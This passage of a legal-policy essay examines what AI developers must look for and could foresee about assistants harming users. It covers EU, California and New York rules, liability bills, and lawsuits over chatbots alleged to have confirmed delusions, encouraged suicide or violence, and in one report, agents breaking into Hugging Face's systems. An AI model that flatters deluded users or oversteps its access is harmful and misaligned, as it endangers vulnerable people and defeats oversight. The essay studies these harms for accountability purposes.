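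That second link is hard to prove because the harm happens away from the platform and is also common among people who never used an assistant. If one adult in 4,000 has a first episode of psychosis each year, about 22,500 of 90 million users would have one even if the assistant harmed nobody. Chance alone would typically shift that number by about 150 either way, so 91 extra cases would not stand out in the total. As with Vioxx, detecting them would probably take a controlled trial. A developer could randomly assign users to two versions of its assistant, but it would still need to find out who fell ill.

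Rapid updates also weaken the evidence. The injuries that Wyeth should have analysed together all involved the same drug, though they occurred over more than three decades. If an assistant gets a major update every ten weeks and the developer receives one credible complaint a week, it will have only about ten complaints about each version. The developer has to decide whether complaints about the last version apply to the new one. It can check by rerunning the old conversations, so it has a weak excuse if it disregards old complaints without checking.

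Fast updates help users once the developer has found a fault. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after the rollout finished. In Merck's case, almost two years passed between the full count of heart attacks and a revised label.

### Models with published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these advantages. Other people run the model on their own computers, so the developer receives no transcripts and can't force them to install an update. It may see how many people downloaded the model from its own site, but one download could serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million users.

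A developer that publishes its model for others to download can still read complaints, incident databases and research. Outsiders can also study a published model more closely than one they reach through a website, because they can rerun a case on exactly the same version for as long as they keep a copy. A company that offers the model through its own app can monitor its users' conversations, as the original developer could have done if it had offered the model itself.

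Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants people rely on for long periods are fiduciaries, who must act in their users' interests as a trustee would. In his account, whoever controls the monitoring owes users a duty of care in monitoring, and companies that share control share the duty. He leaves open whether any such duty applies when users run an open-weight model themselves.

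It would be unreasonable to expect a developer to know what happened in conversations it could not see. But the developer chose to release the weights, knowing that it would learn little afterwards and could not recall them. It therefore has more reason to look, before release, for failures that another company might reasonably leave to monitoring.

### The privacy objection

This monitoring requires a person or a program to read what people tell an assistant in private. One reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's account used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. In the long-conversation example, the classifier wrongly flags about 18 million conversations a year. People who expect a stranger to read their messages may stop asking for help, even if they have nobody else to ask.

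Defenders of monitoring can reply that most of it doesn't need human readers. With the second review described earlier, staff would read about 180,000 innocent conversations a year instead of 18 million. That would still affect many people, but access rules, deletion dates and removing names would reduce the intrusion. Balendran and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive reports in private databases that only designated analysts can open. They also mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is included. Noise of one or two cases would hardly change a daily count of 250.

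Many developers already store and analyse conversations to improve their products. A company that studies its users' messages to make its assistant more popular can't convincingly cite privacy as a reason not to check the same messages for signs that people are coming to harm. The privacy objection is more persuasive from a company that keeps no conversations, provided that it tells users so and tests more thoroughly before release.

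Letting users opt out as a compromise would bias the results. A man who thinks his doctors are poisoning him may well refuse to let a company read his messages, so the developer would miss some of the people most at risk. It could partly make up for this by testing with simulated users and by studying transcripts that people like Brooks volunteer.

Privacy is a stronger objection to intervening in someone's life than to counting failures. A developer needs a few hundred flagged conversations, without names, to learn that its assistant confirms delusions. But it has to identify a user to warn his family or call the police, and it would be acting on a judgement that may be wrong. If it acted on the classifier's flags alone, it would be wrong about 220 times for every time it was right.

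Users can't easily check any of these arrangements. As Lange points out, they have no access to a developer's monitoring systems and can't verify that the developer is acting in their interests. They couldn't tell if a company read conversations it had promised to keep private, or never looked for the harm it had promised to watch for. An independent auditor could inspect a sample of the company's access records and flagged cases without publishing anyone's conversation.

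## What do AI laws and codes require a developer to look for?

An auditor needs a rule to check a company's work against. Drug makers have a regulation that defines which harms are serious and sets a deadline for reporting them. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had comparable rules only since August 2025, and most of these concern disasters. A developer could comply with nearly all of them without testing whether its assistant confirms users' delusions.

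### Foreseeability in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for high-risk systems require the company to assess the dangers of the intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company that sells a tool to help recruiters sort applications should expect some recruiters to reject people on the tool's score alone.

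This definition helps little with a general-purpose model, which has no fixed purpose for a user to depart from. It also doesn't cover the man in the long-conversation example, who used his assistant in an ordinary way.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act relies on the idea of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

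As in negligence law, the words "reasonably foreseeable" cover dangers that the developer's staff never thought of. But the definition doesn't name any dangers. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act* calls the definition circular at first glance and, for guidance, refers to the Act's preamble, which mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, including red teaming, to identify and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026.

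### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how many days "undue delay" allows. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes a detailed way for developers to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. The European Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

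A company that signs the code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes risks to public mental health.

Whether reinforced delusions belong on the company's list is debatable. They fit better under public mental health than under harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as strategically targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, since a much weaker model can also flatter a deluded user. The best reply is that few weaker models could hold a convincing conversation for hours, and that under the Code, a risk's growth with the number of users is a sign that it is systemic.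 Before deciding, the company must consider what it knows about similar models, so it would have to take account of OpenAI's published estimates of users with signs of psychosis, even if it then left delusions off the list.

For each risk on the list, the company must gather information from beyond its own model. The Code suggests searching the web, reviewing research and incident databases, and interviewing experts and members of the public, including vulnerable groups. A company may choose among these methods, but its search must be broad and deep enough for the risk. This requirement is close to the standard in *Feldman*, which covered reasonably obtainable information.

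The company's evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond generally accepted best practice. A company therefore can't defend weak tests by showing that its competitors' are equally weak. The tests must use large enough samples and match the way people are expected to use the model. For most risks, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for evaluation. Qualified outsiders must usually test the model too.

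The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. This is the closest any of these laws and codes comes to requiring a search for failures that nobody has yet described. However, a company only has to do this testing to understand systemic risks it has already identified. If it left delusions off its list of systemic risks, the Code would not require it to test its model in long conversations with simulated deluded users.

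After release, a company that runs its own assistant must monitor the model in that assistant and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The initial report is due within two days if the model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, it must update the report at least every four weeks.

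These reporting duties seem broader than the duty to search. Their plain wording would require the developer to report the man's injury within 15 days, even if it had not classed delusions as a systemic risk. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the criteria for reporting remain unclear, so a developer might dispute that it had to report the injury. If it learned of all 91 injuries a year in the long-conversation example, there would be about four every 15 days, and the Code would let it report similar cases together.

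The 15 days begin when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, but it can't just wait for someone to complain. It has to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users about any direct channel for reporting incidents. A company that had signed the Code would therefore have promised to look for reports such as a newspaper article based on the man's family's account of his case.

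### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is a narrower successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

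Both laws apply to developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties concern catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

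The assistant in the long-conversation example seriously injures more than 50 people a year (91). But each injury is a separate incident, and talking to a deluded user isn't any of the three things, so neither law would require the developer to look for this failure or report it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

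California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release a model. Neither law lists the tests a developer must run, so the developer chooses them. An analysis for the California State Assembly says that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The RAISE Act requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail".

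In California, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only each state's attorney general can seek these penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

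AI developers must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, but the definition of catastrophic risk includes the word "foreseeable". Read literally, this excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, so a developer might argue that it had nothing to report. Drug makers, by contrast, must report serious events most urgently when those events are unexpected. AI developers must still report any loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, whether or not it was foreseeable.

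California and New York also start their deadlines differently:

| Rule | When the deadline starts to run | Time allowed | Does it cover the man's injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably |
| SB 53 | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
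| RAISE Act | When the developer concludes that an incident occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |

Under the New York rule, a developer can't gain time by delaying its conclusion that an incident occurred. But no deadline starts until the developer has learned the facts, even if it should have learned them sooner. For example, Anthropic's staff came across a January incident in August. Even if the incident had been serious enough to report, the seven months before they found it would not have counted toward any of these deadlines.

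SB 53 does make it harder for developers to claim ignorance in some cases. A large developer must let employees who assess catastrophic risks report concerns internally and anonymously, and must normally share those reports with its directors and officers every quarter. Developers must also publish a way for the public to contact them. But SB 53 doesn't require them to pass the public's reports to their safety teams, which is what Allan Brooks needed when he wrote to OpenAI about his month of delusions.

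Other laws address some everyday harms. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, says that some states are considering rules for companion chatbots and mental health treatment. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. That procedure may not help a user who has delusions but never expresses suicidal thoughts, such as a man who believes that his doctors are poisoning him.

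### Federal promises and bills

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with President Trump. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the accord includes protections against unintended access to systems.

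The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

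None of these commitments specifies a failure that the team or the auditor must look for. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies have standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. If a company's standards cover only weapons and cyberattacks, the auditor could give the company a perfect report even if its assistant kept confirming users' delusions.

Congress has considered going further. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a burst of activity in June 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on recent and pending state laws. A federal law that copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would also leave out everyday harms. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September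 2025, would treat AI systems as products for liability purposes and let injured people sue under federal law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Strict liability in the model bills

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills for state legislatures that would determine who pays for harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises one that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. A catastrophe would mean at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly.

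This bill counts harm over a year, so separate injuries could add up, which SB 53 doesn't allow. The assistant would still need to injure more than five times as many people to reach the threshold.

Foreseeability would still matter for developers that publish their models' weights. For five years after release, such a developer would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from other people's versions of the model. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm is a concession to companies that can't control what others do with their models. But it would also bring back the argument about what the developer should have known, in cases where the developer has the least evidence of how people use its model.

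The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would help the man's family more, because it has no minimum number of victims and includes severe psychological harm among the dangers developers should test for. It would treat a model's harmful output as part of the product, whether or not anyone foresaw that output. The family would still have to prove a defect, and to win a claim about a missing warning, they would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the risk.

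When deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer's red teamers had enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures. It would also consider whether the developer retested the model after a material change. Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

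Following the state of the art would not guarantee a successful defence under this bill. Developers could reasonably complain that they would never know when they had tested enough, though negligence law has always left companies with some of the same uncertainty.

### What compliance or breach proves in a negligence case

Under a rule called negligence per se, many American courts treat a defendant that broke a safety statute as automatically negligent unless it had a good excuse. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. Some other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. In general, the rule applies only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim.

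The English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874) is the classic example of that limit. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the law required pens to stop disease from spreading among animals, so the sheep's owner could not rely on the breach. The family in the long-conversation example would have the same problem if the developer had broken SB 53, because California's legislature passed that law to prevent catastrophes. Similarly, under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect from a broken safety rule only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

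Victims of a catastrophe would be in a stronger position. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that shuts down several hospitals, and its developer had skipped a test it promised in its published framework. The victims could argue that the developer violated the statute by not following its framework. The developer would answer that only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and the RAISE Act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue for violations. The victims could reply that they are suing for ordinary negligence, which both laws preserve.

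A judge might still hesitate to give a company's own document the force of law, because the law would then treat a developer that had promised to run a test differently from one that skipped the same test without having promised to run it. But the broken promise would be good evidence of carelessness, since it would show that the company had thought the test worth running. As with any skipped test, the victims would also need to show that it would have revealed the danger.

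Complying with a safety statute is weaker evidence of reasonable care than violating it is of negligence. American courts generally treat these statutes as a minimum, so a company can obey one and still be negligent. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from liability. Compliance is most persuasive when lawmakers considered the same danger and decided what precautions were enough. Full compliance with SB 53 would do little to show that a developer took reasonable care over delusions, because the law doesn't require developers to consider them.

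Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards also have some legal force in the United States already, because courts often look to standards to decide what was reasonable. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. The judge was Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula for weighing precautions.

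CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code of Practice may shape expectations of developers worldwide. An American family could therefore cite it as evidence of what careful developers do, even against a company that never signed it. The company would reply that the Code's methods are meant for systemic risks and would be excessive for ordinary ones. That is a fair objection to 20 days of specialist testing, but it is weak when applied to searching incident databases, which takes little effort.

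The reports that developers file could also become evidence. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the family could not get them from the state through a records request. But the exemptions don't stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copies. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Like the public incident databases, that summary would be evidence of what other developers could have known.

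## What do lawsuits say AI developers knew?

Bereaved families, injured users and state governments are trying to prove in court what AI developers knew. Most of their cases concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, so they resemble the long-conversation example. As of early December 2026, none had produced a verdict, and much of the evidence is still what the plaintiffs allege.

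### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, in April 2023. He became attached to a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

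Her evidence of what the founders knew predates the app. She alleges that they developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that people would "ascribe too much meaning" to the text such models produce, and a research paper raised the same concern that year. The founders then left to start their own company.

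In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so Conway made no finding about what anyone knew.

The companies argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. In Florida such a duty can arise when a defendant takes custody of someone, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son. But Florida courts also impose a duty on anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", if they can control the risk. Judge Conway held that Garcia's allegations met this test because Garcia claimed that the defendants knew of the app's dangers and released it anyway, and the judge did not ask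 whether they could have foreseen her son's death in particular.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge. It isn't enough that a defendant ignored red flags or was negligent or even reckless in not knowing. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models and that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. Judge Conway compared Google with a bank whose own fraud investigator had examined a swindler's accounts and found unusual activity. If Garcia's allegations were true, the judge thought, Google might plausibly have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

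This would have been harder to prove at trial. The employees were concerned about users reading too much into a chatbot's words, which closely matches the defect Garcia alleged, that the characters seemed human. But that concern is much less specific than a warning that a teenager might kill himself, and the reports were about LaMDA rather than the app.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words, which could have defeated the claims regardless of what the companies knew. Judge Conway declined to hold at that stage that the words were speech. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, overstates her order by treating it as a decision that the words are not protected speech.

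The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will weigh the evidence. Goldman had suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope about how such lawsuits end.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, they allege that the company's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents also allege that ChatGPT's memory included his age and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

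On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and the software gave it a self-harm score of 0%. OpenAI could argue that its system gave no warning at the most important moment. His parents could reply that a company relying on this software should have found out how badly the software judged such photographs.

The parents allege that the software tracked Adam's crisis as it happened, which would mean OpenAI had the scores on file. If someone instead ran the software on his messages after his death, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have learned. The parents also argue that the company could have learned of his isolation and his plans by analysing his conversations as a whole.

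The plaintiffs infer from a report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company had tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with single prompts. GPT-4o had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with conversations of several turns. The longer tests may also have used harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. The result is still good evidence that a more realistic test would have exposed a weakness, and OpenAI seems to have had the knowledge to run such a test in 2024.

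On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, and that it had "learned over time" about this. The parents call this an admission that the company knew, but a statement from August 2025 could describe something staff discovered after April. Dated internal messages and test results could show when they learned of it.

The parents also cite warnings by staff. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch the day before a Google event, and that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled employees who wanted more time for red teaming. These allegations suggest that the company knew its testing was incomplete. They are weaker evidence of what further testing would have found, particularly since the team that described its work as "squeezed" evaluated catastrophic risks rather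 than conversations with unhappy teenagers.

The best evidence that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm may be its own published guidelines for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version, published two months before Adam died, OpenAI acknowledged that an assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions, and gave self-harm instructions as an example. OpenAI can point out that the same guidelines told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The parents answer that the company had weakened its precautions. Until May 2024 its guidelines had told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, but the new ones told it not to "change or quit the conversation" when someone raised mental health. If the jury accepts that OpenAI foresaw the danger, it will still have to decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

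OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death and had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also cited his statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

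PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI also blamed "unforeseeable use", among other kinds of misuse. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's answer, because a company that forbids people to use its product for suicide, and trains it to direct suicidal users to help, has plainly foreseen that suicidal people will use it. The phrase may not matter much, since defendants often list every defence they might need. The argument about causation is stronger because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew.

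The case is at an early stage. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 others in January 2026 so the parties can share evidence and argue common legal issues together. In August another judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

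The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also lists a suit by Allan Brooks, the man who wrote to OpenAI's support staff about his month of delusions. He can show that people at the company received his complaint, but his delusions had ended by then. His letters may therefore be more useful as evidence for people who were harmed later.

### The Soelberg deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. The executor of his mother's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court in December 2025, and his own estate sued in a federal court later that month. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. This case is among the closest to the long-conversation example.

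OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the first. He refused in April 2026, saying the state case might not resolve the federal one, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen either death.

In one example that does bear on that question, he wrote that a claim about a missing warning depends on the company's "knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk", and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of his harming his mother. If a court adopted that distinction, evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users would not automatically prove that it should have expected violence against their relatives. The mother's estate would prefer a description that covers both deaths, such as "a user acted on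 a delusion that the assistant had confirmed". As in *Hughes* and *Doughty*, the result may depend on which description the court chooses.

### The Florida State University shooting

Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the plaintiff's claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him.

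Because this argument is about one man's plan, the plaintiff could reply that OpenAI should have known that some of its users would plan violence, and that under the rule Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, a general risk is enough to create a duty. OpenAI would have a good answer if the only precaution she could suggest were warning the victims, since nobody can warn of a particular attack without knowing about it. Its answer would be weaker if she could show that a safer model would have refused to encourage the man.

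### The suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

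The states' examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and delusions. To show what OpenAI knew, they cite whistleblowers and other internal critics, who indicated that the company should have been aware of the dangers but kept releasing models without enough testing. They also cite OpenAI's own account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

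A state that accuses OpenAI of misleading the public avoids some of the families' difficulties, because it doesn't have to show that OpenAI knew about a particular user or that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can compare what the company told the public with what its staff had found. Where the law requires knowledge, constructive knowledge may be enough. Idaho's consumer protection law, for example, covers a business that knows, or with due care should know, that it is misleading people.

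The value of the whistleblowers' evidence will depend on how detailed it is. An employee who saw test results showing that ChatGPT encouraged delusions could prove far more than one who thought that releases were generally too fast. With only the second employee's testimony, the states would still need to connect the haste to a danger that OpenAI concealed or should have discovered.

### Knowledge about users in general and about one user

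A developer can know that its assistant endangers some users without knowing which ones. In the long-conversation example, a developer that knew about the 250 failures a day would have reason to retrain the model and warn everyone who uses it. The family could use that knowledge to argue that the design was unsafe or that the developer failed to warn users. But they would normally need evidence that the developer knew, or should have known, about the man himself to argue that it should have closed his account or alerted someone.

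Courts have considered before what a professional who knows that someone is dangerous must do. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did so. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to follow that ruling in 1991, partly because psychiatrists find it so hard to predict violence. A chatbot's developer can also argue against such a duty on the ground that its staff read almost none of its users' conversations, whereas a therapist listens to each patient.

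That argument fails once somebody has told the developer about a user. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that she sent OpenAI an abuse notice, and that OpenAI acknowledged it as "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation.

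The dates of her notice and OpenAI's reply should show which version of events is right. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

There may be much less evidence about the individual user in the case of Mathias Habib, who died aged 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers brought one of the suits filed on 14 October, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations about suffering and death. If he wrote little that a classifier would flag as a crisis, the claim would have to rest mainly on what OpenAI knew about teenagers in general.

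Each case also adds to general knowledge. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a recent suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. If those conversations took place after December 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim it had no warning that delusional users might attack their relatives, because the Soelberg suits had already made that allegation. An allegation gives a developer reason to investigate, even though it doesn't prove that the product is dangerous.

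### Does an automated flag count as knowledge?

If OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages while he was alive, but nobody at the company read any of them, a court would have to decide whether the company knew he was in danger.

Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A classifier is not an employee, and the American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. On this view, a company does not know about a classifier's flag until an employee sees it, though the company may be at fault for having nobody review the flags.

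The families can argue that this is too generous to a company that built the detector to find people in danger. They could draw a comparison with American commercial law. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, an organisation has notice of a fact from the time the fact would have reached the right person if the organisation had kept reasonable routines for passing on important information. That rule governs business transactions, but a judge could apply the same reasoning to flags that a company had no reasonable system for reviewing.

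Not every flag should count as knowledge. The classifier in the long-conversation example raises about 50,000 false alarms a day, and a company cannot know something that is untrue. A large number of flags on one account is stronger evidence. If software wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, a user who sent 10,000 harmless messages would collect about ten false flags. Chance alone would almost never produce 377. The errors might share a cause, such as a user writing a novel about suicide, and Adam's parents acknowledge that he once told ChatGPT he was building a character. But a reviewer could probably have resolved that doubt by reading some of the messages.

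For most of the claims in *Raine*, the parents don't need to prove that the flags gave OpenAI actual knowledge. Negligence and missing-warning claims require only that the company should have known, and under the old rule in *Zdunek*, hundreds of flags would be a strong reason to inquire. Actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which the parents also seek. In California, a plaintiff seeking them must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for that conduct. An unread flag could not prove this by itself, but a senior manager's decision to leave such flags unread might help prove it.

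Some precautions work without any person knowing that a user is at risk. The Raines point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books. OpenAI could similarly have programmed it to end a conversation, or show a stronger warning, after a certain number of flags. Experts may disagree about whether ending a conversation helps a suicidal person, but OpenAI can't settle that dispute about the right precaution by saying that nobody had read the flags.

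No court has yet decided whether unread flags count as a developer's knowledge, whether knowing that some users are in danger obliges a developer to look for them individually, or what a competent developer should have known about long conversations by a particular date. The coordinated California cases could raise all three questions, unless the parties settle first, as they did in *Garcia*.

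## Does liability discourage developers from looking for failures?

Much of the evidence against OpenAI in these lawsuits comes from OpenAI itself. The Raine family's lawyers found in a report published by the company that GPT-4o scored 73.5% in longer conversations. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer not to run such tests.

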